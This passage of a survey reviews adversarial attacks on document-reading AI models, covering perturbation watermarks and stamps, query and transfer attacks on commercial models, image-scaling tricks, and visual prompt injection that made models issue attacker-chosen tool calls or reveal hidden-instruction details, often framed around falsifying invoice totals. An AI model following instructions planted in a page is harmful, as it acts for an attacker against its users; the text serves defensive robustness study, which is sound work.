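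This experiment provides the strongest causal evidence in the study because it manipulates the intermediate result directly, but it doesn't show that the reading stage is robust. Han and colleagues computed the perturbation against the layout stage's visual tokens. The reading stage receives the same pixels at a different scale, so a perturbation made for the stretched page may not work there. An attack computed against the cut-out blocks might make the reading stage fail instead.

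### Lost blocks in other parsers

Parsers can lose blocks even without a computed attack. In *How Do Document Parsers Break?* (May 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues tested MinerU 2.7.6 and PP-StructureV3, two parsers that use separate programs to find blocks and to read them. They added 29 kinds of marks to 1,000 pages, including creases, round stamps, thin lines and erased rectangles, and compared each parser's output before and after.

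Their measure, the block-level structural loss rate, is the share of blocks in the clean output that have no surviving match in the new output. To find a match, they take the new block that overlaps the old one most. It counts as a survivor if it passes two tests:

- The area the two blocks share is at least 10% of the area they cover together.
- The longest sequence of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, is at least half as long as the longer text.

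If a page has 20 blocks, and a stamp makes one disappear and leaves another with only 30% of its text, the loss rate is 2/20, or 10%. The measure can detect when a parser drops an invoice total, but not when it misreads a digit. If "Total due $1,250.00" becomes "Total due $9,250.00", 18 of its 19 characters survive, so the block counts as intact.

Chen and colleagues then tested how well this loss rate predicts the character error rate, averaging both over the 1,000 pages for each kind of mark. They report R², the share of the variation in the error rate that a straight-line fit to the loss rate accounts for.

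| Predictor of character errors | MinerU | PP-StructureV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the page the mark covers | 0.384 | 0.110 |
| Structural loss rate | 0.727 | 0.916 |

The area of a mark is clearly a poor guide to damage. The high figures for structural loss are less impressive than they look, because structural loss and character errors are both measured by comparing the same two outputs, and a block that vanishes raises both. For PP-StructureV3, the loss of text from blocks that stayed in place predicts character errors with an R² of 0.900, while the loss of block positions reaches only 0.186. The result for this parser is therefore largely one measure of changed text predicting another. Also, unlike the area of a mark, the loss rate is known only after the parser runs.

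A second experiment avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues had a language model use the parsers' output to answer 975 questions about 349 pages. They compared two marks that each covered about 0.1% of the page, one that erased a spot and one meant to interfere with the layout. With MinerU, exact answers fell from 63.5% to 63.1% after the erasure and to 56.2% after the layout mark. With PP-StructureV3, they fell from 63.6% to 63.1% and 58.1%. The layout mark removed the answer from the parsed text for 12% to 14% of the questions, compared with 1% to 2% for the erasure. The marks differed in both shape and position, so the test doesn't isolate one property, but it shows that the harm depends on more than the area covered.

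The researchers also tested their measure on four ordinary kinds of damage: random noise, blur, JPEG compression and brightness changes, each at three strengths. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between structural loss and character errors was 0.979 for MinerU and 0.937 for PP-StructureV3. A high correlation was likely because stronger damage should raise both quantities. For single pages, the correlations were lower, at 0.845 and 0.805. These tests support using the loss rate as a warning sign that needs no correct transcript, but they provide little evidence about causes inside the parser.

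### A decoder that fills in missing text

The decoder could also cause a wrong answer, since it has learned which words usually follow each other. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) introduced a model that makes this easy to study because the user can choose how many visual tokens represent a page, such as 64 in Tiny mode, 100 in Small and 256 in Base.

In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (January 2026), Liang, Ying and colleagues rendered the text of 112 English pages as clean images. They then made versions with less predictable text. In one, they replaced key words with absurd ones of similar shape, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". In another, they replaced every word with random letters in mixed case.

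| Mode | Visual tokens | Ordinary text | Absurd words | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 64 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 19.8% |
| Small | 100 | 95.2% | 91.6% | 42.1% |
| Base | 256 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 61.7% |

The study's headline result, a fall in accuracy from about 90% to 20%, applies only to Tiny mode. Liang and colleagues didn't run this test on DeepSeek-OCR's modes with 400 or more tokens. But even Base mode lost more than a third of its accuracy on random letters.

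Some of the errors look like guesses. DeepSeek-OCR transcribed "ayreadl" as "already" and "eepetadr" as "expected", ordinary words that fit an English sentence better than what was on the page. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) likewise argues that the language knowledge that helps models read may also lead them to rewrite imperfect text without warning.

Guessing may not explain the whole drop, though. A random letter carries more information than a letter in an English word, which can be partly predicted from its neighbours. Sixty-four visual tokens may be too few for the encoder to record all the letters, in which case even a decoder that never guessed would fail. The rise from 20% to 62% with four times as many tokens also fits this explanation.

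Other models had the same difficulty to varying degrees. Qwen2.5-VL fell from 98.1% to 46.9%, and Nougat, which uses Donut's architecture to read scientific papers, fell from 96.8% to 37.9%. The larger version of MonkeyOCR still scored 80.0%. PaddleOCR, which separates finding text from recognising it, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%, so software could still read the letters.

Liang and colleagues changed the words themselves and rendered them clearly. These weren't adversarial tests, because nobody computed pixel changes to mislead a model. The results suggest that if an attack weakened the visual evidence for a word, the decoder might supply a fluent substitute, which people would be slower to notice than gibberish. An invoice amount is harder to predict from its surroundings than a word in a sentence, so knowledge of English would do little to correct a damaged digit. Liang and colleagues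 didn't test tables or similar material in any depth.

### Encoder or decoder?

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, from August 2026, describes attacks that compute gradients only through the vision encoder, which has between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four models tested. Untargeted attacks that altered pixels by up to about 13 brightness levels changed the meaning of the model's description of a photograph in at least 93% of cases for every model. Targeted attacks with the same limit succeeded in 2% to 41% of cases.

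On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds, while one through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without succeeding. The study shows that access to the encoder is enough to cause failures. Despite its title, it doesn't show that the encoder is the weakest part, because it never attacks the connector or the decoder separately. It also has no random-noise control, and a small language model judged whether two one-sentence descriptions differed, so some of the untargeted successes may be harmless changes of emphasis.

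In October 2026, Arokiaraj and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about Qwen2.5-VL. They altered 200 photographs to make the model write "A coconut." and then examined its layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to vectors from earlier layers. This shows how highly each layer ranks a given token among the 152,064 in the vocabulary.

At the point where the visual tokens enter the language model, the attack had raised the rank of "coconut" by 5,724 places for 38 photographs on which it succeeded, and by 3,619 for a sample of 50 on which it failed. At the last layer, the word still ranked 3,754 places higher than without the attack in the first group, but 1,580 places lower in the second. The two groups diverged around layers 15 to 18 of the decoder's 28. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the attack corrupts the encoder to a similar degree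 in both groups and that the decoder determines the outcome.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this. The shift at the decoder's entrance was 58% larger in the group where the attack succeeded, so it isn't obvious that the groups' shifts were "comparable", as the researchers say. They also sorted the photographs partly by how well the first stage of the attack had worked on the encoder, so the groups were bound to differ there. The evidence is also correlational, because the researchers couldn't replace the vectors at a given layer and see whether the answer changed.

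Another of their results looks like a measurement error. They report that, after the word "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th for all 200 photographs, with and without the attack, and they take this as a fixed property of the model. But different pictures should shift the ranking at least slightly, so the calculation may have left the picture out.

The two studies can both be partly right. Corrupting the visual tokens is enough to make a model fail. The watermark attack also shows this, because Han and colleagues never used the language model's weights. Making the model output a chosen phrase is harder, and the decoder's learned language patterns may affect whether the phrase appears. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) traces text reading in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL to a small set of attention heads, the units within a layer that select which tokens to draw on. The paper covers normal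 reading, but researchers could test whether an attack makes these heads select the wrong parts of the page.

### Which mechanisms have been tested on Pix2Struct and Donut?

Only the decoder's ability to answer without visual evidence has been tested directly on these two models, and the test didn't involve an attack. In that test, Pinto and colleagues blanked out answers on training pages. Even copies of the models that had never trained on those pages could supply some of the missing answers, mostly page, table and figure numbers or the names of frequently mentioned organisations. Both decoders can therefore produce a plausible answer when the page no longer shows one.

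Donut gave memorised answers steadily more often as the training resolution fell. Pinto and colleagues suggest that harder-to-read text makes the model more likely to memorise during training. Similarly, DeepSeek-OCR depended more on familiar language when it had less visual detail.

Nobody appears to have repeated the placement experiment on Pix2Struct or Donut. Pintore and colleagues always put their patch in the bottom-right corner. If the explanation for Qwen2.5-VL is right, position should matter less for Pix2Struct than for Donut, whose encoder works in local windows. A fair test would move the same patch around the page. For Pix2Struct, it would also need to keep the image's mean and standard deviation fixed so that normalisation stays the same.

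The routing swap has no exact equivalent in Pix2Struct or Donut because neither has a separate layout stage, but researchers could swap visual tokens instead. In Donut, they could take the tokens of an altered invoice, replace only those from the patched corner with their clean versions, and rerun the decoder. If this restored the correct answer, the decoder had been using the corner tokens directly. If the correct answer returned only after they replaced the tokens around the total, the encoder had spread the patch's effect to that part of the page.

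## Attacks on page classifiers and OCR pipelines, for comparison

Pix2Struct and Donut compete with page classifiers, which assign a whole page to a type such as invoice or letter, and with pipelines that have a separate OCR step. Researchers have attacked both of these designs, and their experiments help distinguish the weaknesses of any network that takes pixels as input from those specific to networks that also generate the answer as text.

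### Page classifiers

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification*, Fronteau, Paran and Shabou (2023) attacked two standard image networks on 1,000 pages from RVL-CDIP, the dataset with 16 page types. The attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 brightness levels. The table gives the share of pages each network labelled correctly.

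| Network | Clean pages | One gradient step | 20 steps | 20 steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 90.8% | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50 | 89.0% | 25.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Twenty attack steps made at least 99% of the correct labels wrong on both networks, and one step made more than 70% wrong. Adversarial training kept accuracy at 84% or higher under the same attacks. The budget is smaller than the 8 levels that made Pix2Struct write a chosen phrase, but this attack succeeded if it produced any of 15 wrong labels.

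These networks probably relied mostly on layout, such as the position of text blocks, rules and logos, and didn't read the text at all. Fronteau and colleagues shrank every page to 240 by 240 pixels, and at that size a digit on our invoice would be about 2 pixels high. The attack also changed the shrunken image directly, whereas someone who submits a full-size scan would need changes that survive the shrinking.

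Dong, Kang, Pintor and Karatzas (2025), in *Position-Aware Stamp-Like Adversarial Attack for Document Classification*, used a patch that looks like an ink stamp, because an ordinary adversarial patch would look suspicious on a document. They varied the stamp's colour, size, shape and position on RVL-CDIP pages and found that position was crucial. They then optimised the stamp and its position together, which lowered the classifiers' accuracy further.

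Pintore and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for their patches, but they kept their patch in the bottom-right corner. If position matters as much for Donut, an attacker could achieve a success rate well above the under 20% they report for patches. Some of the effect on classifiers may come from obstruction, though, since any stamp over a letterhead hides a clue to the page type. Testing a plain stamp in the same place would show how much of the effect is due to obstruction.

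### Early attacks on text recognisers

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, attacked Tesseract, a popular open-source OCR program, using full access to its weights. Tesseract finds the text on a page, cuts it into lines and gives each line to a neural network. For every three columns of pixels, the network outputs a probability for each character and for a blank. The software then merges repeated characters and removes the blanks, so "c, a, a, blank, t, t" becomes "cat". Many sequences reduce to the same word, so the attacker's loss adds up the probabilities of all that reduce to the target.

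Song and Shmatikov altered images of words so that Tesseract would read them as antonyms with similar spellings, such as "fire" for "hire". They tried 120 pairs in 16 fonts, and in 14 of the fonts Tesseract read at least 90% of the altered words as their opposites. In an image of a whole email, they made it read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21" and "5 minutes" as "50 minutes". Changing dates and numbers is much closer to invoice fraud than making a model write "No Answer", but one email isn't enough to estimate a success rate for numbers.

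The attacker has to compute a separate perturbation for each line of text because Tesseract's network draws on neighbouring characters. A change that turns "include" into "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally". Tesseract also rejects images that are too noisy and outputs nothing, while Pix2Struct and Donut have no built-in step for this. This made attacks on printed text difficult. In one case, Song and Shmatikov got Tesseract to read a printed and rescanned "superiority" as "inferiority", but the perturbation had to be about five times as large as a digital one, and Tesseract usually rejects images altered that strongly.

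They also tested how OCR errors affected a second program, which classified film reviews as positive or negative. They worked out which word changes would mislead this program most, then altered the images so that Tesseract would make those changes. They used 250 reviews from each of two collections, all of which the program had originally classified correctly. Its accuracy fell to 5% on one collection and 0% on the other. Changing 1% to 2% of the words was enough to cause the drop to 0%.

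In *FAWA* (2020), Chen, Sun and Xu hid a similar attack in a watermark and tested it on Calamari-OCR, another line-by-line reader. The attack produced the chosen letter or word every time. A plain watermark alone cut accuracy from 100% to 6.6% in Courier, a thin font, and to between 53% and 77% in four others. An untargeted success rate would therefore have shown little about the attack, but the targeted result is informative because a plain watermark would rarely produce the chosen word by accident. Computing the watermark's pixels to favour the correct text instead restored accuracy to 100%.

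This attack also depended on the watermark's position. When the team moved the watermark about 10 pixels to the side of the target letter, success fell to between 36% and 45% in four fonts and to 83% in Courier, even with much larger changes. Han and colleagues cite FAWA as the precedent for their watermark attack, which worked on Qwen2.5-VL even when the marks mostly avoided the text. They counted any wrong answer as a success, which is an easier goal than producing a chosen letter. Still, the difference in results is consistent with the models' designs, because a line reader's output depends mainly on nearby pixels, while Qwen2.5-VL's encoder connects distant parts of the page.

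FAWA is still used to test OCR systems. For example, *TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues, 2025) tests its proposed defence against FAWA and other attacks.

### Editing the data between the stages

Fronteau and colleagues suggested attacking models that combine a page's image with its OCR text. Nguyen Tien and Le did so in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (June 2025), mainly with LayoutLMv3, which takes the recognised words, a box giving the position of each word or line, and the page image.

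The attacker can edit all three inputs (boxes, text and pixels) within limits. The area a moved box shares with its original must be at least 60% of the area the two cover together, so a box can slide sideways by up to a quarter of its width. The attacker replaces 10% of the characters in the text at random. The pixel edits move the print along with its box and sometimes add ordinary damage such as blur.

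The table shows how far LayoutLMv3's score falls when the boxes enclose whole lines. The score is ANLS for DocVQA and F1 for FUNSD, a set of scanned forms. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. The study labels the falls as percentages, but they appear to be points on a 100-point scale.

| What the attacker edits | FUNSD, random boxes | FUNSD, boxes chosen by PGD | DocVQA, random boxes |
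|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 7.94 | 13.32 | 0.10 |
| Boxes and pixels | 16.24 | 13.24 | 0.01 |
| Boxes and pixels, with added damage | 17.80 | 14.38 | 0.08 |
| Text | 7.31 | – | 34.50 |
| Boxes and text | 16.55 | 22.78 | 35.75 |
| Boxes, pixels and text | 28.91 | 29.18 | 35.42 |

The largest drop on FUNSD was 29.18 points, only 0.27 points more than random edits caused. In two of the scenarios, random boxes lowered performance more than boxes chosen by PGD. Most of the 29.18-point drop therefore reflects LayoutLMv3's sensitivity to disordered input rather than the added effect of choosing edits adversarially.

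Gradients matter more when each box encloses a single word: the full attack lowers F1 by about 15.7 points with PGD and 7.5 with random boxes. Line boxes probably do more damage because they are longer. A line 1,000 pixels wide can slide by 250 pixels, moving all its words with it, while a word 100 pixels wide can slide by only 25.

On DocVQA, moving the boxes made almost no difference, but altering the text lowered the score by about 35 points. Damaged characters in the answers can explain only part of this drop. If LayoutLMv3 still picked the right words, about a tenth of the characters in its answers would be wrong, which would take off roughly 10 points, or somewhat more for very short answers. The rest of the drop probably comes from the model picking the wrong words, because the misspelled text around the answer matches the question less well.

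Other changes to the text can also do more damage than random replacement. When Nguyen Tien and Le used a search to add accents and similar marks to letters, F1 on FUNSD fell by 16.8 points, compared with 7.3 for random replacement.

The same edits affected related models very differently. Changing all three inputs, with boxes computed for LayoutLMv3, lowered F1 on FUNSD by 55.5 points for LayoutLMv2 but by only 6.7 for ERNIE-Layout. Random boxes lowered the scores by 40.8 and 4.5 points respectively, so the size of the drop depended far more on the model than on the use of gradients.

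Someone who only sends an invoice can't make these edits directly. To change the recognised text, an attacker must either fool the OCR program, as Song and Shmatikov did, or get access to the data after OCR. Nguyen Tien and Le fed the altered words and boxes straight into the models, so their results don't show how often an altered page would produce the same errors.

An OCR-free model has no recognised words or boxes for an attacker to edit. Nguyen Tien and Le call its attack surface "fundamentally different" and leave such models to future work. But a company that uses such a model also can't use OCR words and boxes to trace an answer back to its place on the page.

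### The three designs side by side

| | Page classifier | OCR pipeline | OCR-free document model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can touch | The page's pixels | The page's pixels, and with internal access also the recognised words and boxes | The page's pixels |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | A chosen word in the transcript, or a lower score in the program that uses it | A chosen answer, or any answer that differs from the reference |
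| How errors spread | One wrong label can send the whole page to the wrong department | A misread word reaches every program that uses the transcript | A wrong answer goes straight to the user or the next program, and other answers about the page may stay correct |

The number of misread characters poorly predicts how far an error spreads. In *AIRRI*, Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to stop students from copying assignments into a chatbot. They distorted images of nine assignments with stripes, wide spacing and uneven ink, ran three text readers on them, and gave each transcript to ChatGPT to complete the assignment.

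| Text reader | Character error, distorted page | Assignment failure, clean page | Assignment failure, distorted page |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 56.0% | 5.6% | 22.2% |
| GOT-OCR2 | 48.1% | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| Tesseract | 100.0% | 5.6% | 100.0% |

EasyOCR made more character errors than GOT-OCR2, but ChatGPT did better with EasyOCR's transcripts. The difference was only 4 points out of 18, across nine assignments scored from 0 to 2, so it could be chance. ChatGPT could often work out an assignment from a badly damaged transcript, while the film-review program failed after Song and Shmatikov changed a few well-chosen words. An error in an invoice amount is more like the changes to the film reviews, since context may not reveal a wrong digit.

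### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The figures from these studies measure different things, so the smaller one for LayoutLMv3 doesn't show that it is the safest of the three models. The 99% for ResNet50 is the share of correct labels that the attack overturned. The nearly 100% for Pix2Struct is the share of pages on which it wrote one exact phrase, including pages where its original answer was wrong. The 29.18 points for LayoutLMv3 are a fall in an average score after edits to data that Pix2Struct doesn't use.

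Salaun and colleagues also came closest to a matched comparison by applying the same black-box attacks, with the same pixel budgets, to Tesseract, EasyOCR and GOT-OCR2, which converts pixels to text with a single network. The attacks changed only selected lines, and the table gives the character error rate on those lines for the stronger attack.

| Text reader | Budget of 8 | Budget of 64 | Increase (points) |
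|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 4.4% | 49.8% | 45.5 |
| Tesseract | 4.7% | 48.6% | 43.9 |
| GOT-OCR2 | 19.8% | 57.9% | 38.1 |

GOT-OCR2 has the highest final error rate but the smallest increase. Its error rate was already higher before the attack, probably because it is designed for whole pages and was tested on isolated lines. On whole pages, where most lines were unaltered, its error rate at a budget of 64 was only 1.7%. These results give no clear reason to think a single network is safer or weaker than a pipeline.

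The baseline is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the study, GOT-OCR2 has an error rate of 30.7% on clean pages of the same assignments, yet its error rate is 0.0% on whole pages after the attack with a budget of 8. Salaun and colleagues don't explain the difference. A model can't normally read attacked pages so much better than clean ones, so the two tests must have differed in some other way.

A matched experiment could use page classification because all three designs can do it. A classifier outputs a label, an OCR pipeline can pass its transcript to a text classifier, and Donut can write the label as a word. A separate test could compare how accurately pipelines and OCR-free models read a single digit in an invoice total. Sun and colleagues point out that text output has no fixed definition of misclassification, so the researchers would have to choose one beforehand, such as an output of "$9,250.00"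 in place of "$1,250.00".

A fair comparison would give every system the same full-size image files and include only questions that all of them answer correctly on the clean page. The attacker would have the same limit on pixel changes, the same area to change and the same number of attempts against each system, and would adapt the attack to each system's preprocessing. The pipeline would have to run its own OCR on each altered page. Random noise of equal strength would serve as the control.

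## Attacks without access to the model, and cases from deployed systems

Most of the attacks described so far use the model's weights to compute gradients. Anyone can download Pix2Struct and Donut, but a company may use a version it trained privately or a commercial model whose weights are secret. An attacker then has two main options. One is to send the model many slightly different pages and learn from its answers which changes help. The other is to compute the perturbation on a model they have, called a surrogate, and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

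### Learning from the returned text

Sun and colleagues tried the first option on DeepSeek-OCR, which condenses a page into a few hundred visual tokens. Their attacker sees only the output text, not the probabilities, so a change that lowers the model's confidence in a digit has no visible effect until the digit itself changes.

The attacker needs a number to minimise, so Sun and colleagues compare strings. For two strings a and b,

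ρ(a, b) = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

where |a| and |b| are their lengths. To get M, a program finds the longest run of characters that both strings contain, does the same with whatever lies to the left and right of it, and adds up the lengths. "$1,250.00" and "$9,250.00" have ",250.00" and "$" in common, so M is 8 and ρ is 16/18, or 0.89. An untargeted attack lowers the similarity between the output and the clean transcript. A targeted attack lowers 1 − ρ, measured against the text the attacker wants.

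This loss has no gradient that the attacker can compute, so the attack estimates one from small experiments. It draws a random pattern u that covers the whole page, adds a little of it to one copy and subtracts the same amount from another, then compares the two losses. If the first copy scores 0.96 and the second 0.98, the attack moves the page towards the first. With q patterns and a probe size h, the estimate is

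ĝ = (1/q) × Σᵢ [ (L(x + h·uᵢ) − L(x − h·uᵢ)) / 2h ] × uᵢ

Sun and colleagues use four patterns in each round, which takes eight queries, plus one more query to check the updated page. Twenty rounds take 180 queries, and reading the clean page first brings the total to 181. Testing each colour value separately would take over 22 million queries for a single step on our invoice.

The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the estimate gets worse as the image gets larger. With d colour values, an estimate from q random patterns typically has a cosine similarity of about √(q/d) with the true gradient. For four patterns and the invoice's 11.2 million values, that is 0.0006, where 1 is a perfect match. Many probes may also provide no information, because the two copies produce the same text or because rounding and JPEG compression remove the difference between them.

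The step size is another problem. The attack uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each value's update, so the first step moves nearly every value by the full learning rate of 0.03, or 7.65 brightness levels. The main budget is 8 levels, so after one step the noise on the page is already almost as strong as permitted, and its direction is close to random.

At this budget, Sun and colleagues completed the untargeted attack on nine English pages. They counted an attack as successful if the output wasn't empty and its similarity to the clean transcript was at most 0.05. None of the nine attacks succeeded. Nine pages are too few to rule out a useful attack, since an attack that worked on 28% of pages would still fail on all nine about one time in twenty.

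The threshold for a successful attack is also extremely strict. On a demonstration page outside the pilot, DeepSeek-OCR repeated the same passage so many times that its output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. The similarity fell to 0.0571, but this would still have counted as a failed attack. A false amount on an invoice would do far more harm, yet it would barely change the similarity score for a whole page.

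Targeted rewriting didn't work. On the Chinese pages the team chose for this test, the attack didn't change the output. On another demonstration page, it cut the output from 4,182 to 1,151 characters, but the requested phrase never appeared.

Sun and colleagues make clear that this is an unfinished pilot. They had not yet run the comparisons with random noise, blur and JPEG compression, or run the model on the same clean page ten times to measure how much its output varies by itself. Without the noise comparison, it is unclear whether the search caused the repetition or any noise of that strength would have.

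A query attack can work with even less information than a similarity score. ADBA, one of the methods that Salaun and colleagues used on GOT-OCR2 and two older readers, compares two patterns at the same strength and checks only which of them changes the recognised text. If only one does, it keeps that one. ADBA did more damage than the two other query attacks in the study. None of the three was used to make the readers output a chosen text.

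A supplier who emails an invoice usually can't use this approach directly, because the model's answer goes to the customer's payment software, where the supplier can't see it. The approach becomes practical if the customer uses a public service that the supplier can also query. Otherwise, the supplier has to prepare the page in advance and send it once.

### Reusing a watermark made for another model

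Han and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with their adversarial watermarks. They gave the watermarked images of 200 DocVQA pages, with 894 questions, unchanged to models that had not been used to make them. The table shows the share of the target model's correct answers that became wrong.

| Made for | Tested on | Plain watermark | Adversarial watermark | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
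| LLaVA-v1.6 (Mistral) | LLaVA-v1.6 (Vicuna) | 24.17% | 66.28% | 42.11 |
| InternVL2.5, 8B | InternVL2.5, 2B | 12.06% | 50.07% | 38.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 6.06% | 17.09% | 11.03 |
| InternVL2.5, 8B | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 5.20% | 11.35% | 6.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | InternVL2.5, 8B | 9.46% | 12.29% | 2.83 |

The two LLaVA models combine different language models with a vision encoder of the same design, so a perturbation aimed at visual tokens is expected to transfer between them. The attack also transfers between the two InternVL models, whose encoder weights differ, so the attacker doesn't need an exact copy of the target's encoder, at least in this family.

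Attacks don't always transfer between models in the same family, though. The attack that turned nearly all of the 7B Qwen model's correct answers into wrong ones was far less effective against the 3B version.

The effect between Qwen and InternVL is small, and part of it may not be transfer. The pixel changes are stronger in the InternVL watermarks than in the Qwen ones, which may account for some of the 6.15-point rise on Qwen. Han and colleagues compared the transferred images with plain watermarks but not with random noise of equal strength.

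These results matter for a company that has fine-tuned Donut on its own invoices. Its private version would still closely resemble the public one, perhaps more closely than InternVL's 2B model resembles the 8B model, so an attacker could use the public Donut as a surrogate. Pintore and colleagues made and tested each perturbation on the same public model, so their success rates don't apply here.

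### Photographs and commercial models

Commercial models are harder targets because the attacker doesn't know how they process an image or what they were trained on. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that simple transfer attacks work less well on them than on open models, so its attack combines several surrogate models and varies the input during the search.

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made a major advance in attacks on photographs. They first looked at why earlier attacks failed. The perturbations resembled uniform noise with little detail, and in about a fifth of the failures, commercial models described the images vaguely, using words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

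The attack starts with two photographs, one to alter and one showing what the attacker wants the model to recognize instead. Each step takes a random crop covering at least half of the first photograph, enlarges it to full size, and changes the pixels so that the crop's vector moves closer to that of the second photograph. The vectors come from three versions of CLIP, a public image encoder trained on captioned pictures. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, although the photographs were only 224 pixels wide.

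In the follow-up, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that much of this search is wasted because successive crops can have almost unrelated gradients even when they show nearly the same part of the picture. Shifting a crop by a few pixels changes which pixels fall into each of the encoder's patches, which changes the gradient.

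They therefore average the gradients of K crops at each step. If a single crop's gradient has variance σ², and the random parts of two crops' gradients have an average correlation of r, the variance of the average is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × r × σ²

With ten crops and no correlation, the variance falls to a tenth. With a correlation of 0.2, the bound is 0.28σ², and it stays above 0.2σ² however many crops are used. The new method also aims at a few pictures similar to the target. It uses surrogates with patches 14, 16 and 32 pixels wide because perturbations transfer worst between encoders with different patch sizes.

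The table gives results for 100 pairs of photographs at a budget of 16. In the first three columns of results, an attack succeeds if a judging model rates the answer as similar enough to the target picture. The last column uses a stricter test, which requires every keyword that people had assigned to the target.

| Commercial model | 2025 method | 2026 method | 2026 method, two more surrogates | 2026 method, all keywords |
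|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 73% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 75% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 99% | 48% |

With 100 pairs, a rate of 60% is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The choice of measure matters far more. An answer needs a similarity score of only 0.3 to count as a success, so it can omit much of what the target picture shows and still pass. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the answers, including its own.

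On the GPT-6 models, the new method succeeded 44% to 51% of the time at a budget of 8, but no attack in the study exceeded 20% at a budget of 4. Newer models aren't always harder to attack. The 2025 method did much worse on GPT-6 than on GPT-4o. But the 2026 method succeeded on 67% of pairs with Claude 3.7 and 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, though a different model judged the older results.

Extra reasoning does not seem to help much either. OpenAI's o3, which can reason about images step by step, sometimes noticed suspicious marks in the altered photographs, but its final answers still followed the target picture in 98% of cases.

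An attacker who has only public encoders can make current commercial models misdescribe a photograph, but may not be able to make them misread an invoice total. CLIP's vectors summarise what a picture shows, so two invoices that differ in one digit would have almost the same vector. An attack guided by those vectors would have very little signal for changing how a model reads that digit.

### Exact answers on document pages

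Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, ran a test much closer to document reading. They gave models 100 DocVQA pages, each with an ordinary question about the page, and looked for one of two harmful results: the model revealing a private detail from its hidden instructions, or issuing a specific tool call (a machine-readable command to another program) with the name and every argument correct.

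They tried three transfer methods that compute pixel changes on public models. The table gives the success rates on commercial models.

| Method | Goal | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARE | Private detail | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ARE | Tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CoTTA | Private detail | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| CoTTA | Tool call | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| TransferEns | Private detail | 0% | 0% | 0% |
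| TransferEns | Tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third method, TransferEns, is the most informative because the researchers built it to avoid a limitation of ARE and CoTTA, which rely on CLIP and work only at low resolution. Its three surrogates are open vision-language models that accept larger images. It puts no limit on the pixel changes and minimises the cross-entropy of the exact target text. It still failed every time, even on Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model from the same family as one of the surrogates.

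By contrast, Han and colleagues found that images made for one InternVL model often worked on another, probably because their attack had an easier goal. Their watermark only has to make the answer wrong in some way, whereas a tool call has to be correct in every character. Chen, Tsai and colleagues suggest that small differences between models, such as how they split text into tokens, are enough to stop an attack from producing a long, exact output.

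Making a model report a false invoice total falls somewhere between these two goals, because only one digit has to change and the user's question already asks for the amount. The zeros for tool calls therefore don't show whether a transferred perturbation could turn $1,250.00 into $9,250.00. Existing techniques and a few hundred invoices would be enough to test this on a commercial model.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues also tested visual prompt injection, which places readable instructions in the image. The model reads these instructions correctly and follows them even though they come from the page and not from the user, whereas a pixel perturbation makes it misread the page. A person looking at the page can see the injected text.

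It was far more effective than transferred pixel changes. After up to 1,600 attempts per page, with the target's replies guiding the search as in a query attack, it produced the exact tool call on 47% of pages with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and on 85% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers reused text developed against Claude, the rates fell to 20% on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini.

On current evidence, the more pressing danger for a company whose document model can trigger actions is therefore that the model will follow instructions written on the page. Pix2Struct and Donut are probably less exposed, because they learned to extract short answers, not to follow general instructions. However, if Donut accurately copies a command from the page, an agent that reads its output could still follow that command.

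### Pictures that change when a service shrinks them

Many services shrink large images before passing them to the model. An image-scaling attack exploits this step so that the smaller version shows something the original doesn't. Pintore and colleagues credit Xiao and colleagues with introducing the attack, initially against older vision systems with a fixed input size.

The simplest case is a program that shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels, which make up 6.25% of the original, controls the whole small picture, while the changes look like scattered specks in the large one. Other methods combine neighbouring pixels with unequal weights, so an attacker can concentrate on the pixels with the most weight. If every pixel in a block counts equally, the attacker has to change far more of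 the original.

Unlike with the perturbations in the earlier experiments, the model makes no mistake here. If the reduced invoice shows "$9,250.00", a perfect reader will give that answer too. Making the model more robust wouldn't help, because the picture it receives differs from the one a person approves.

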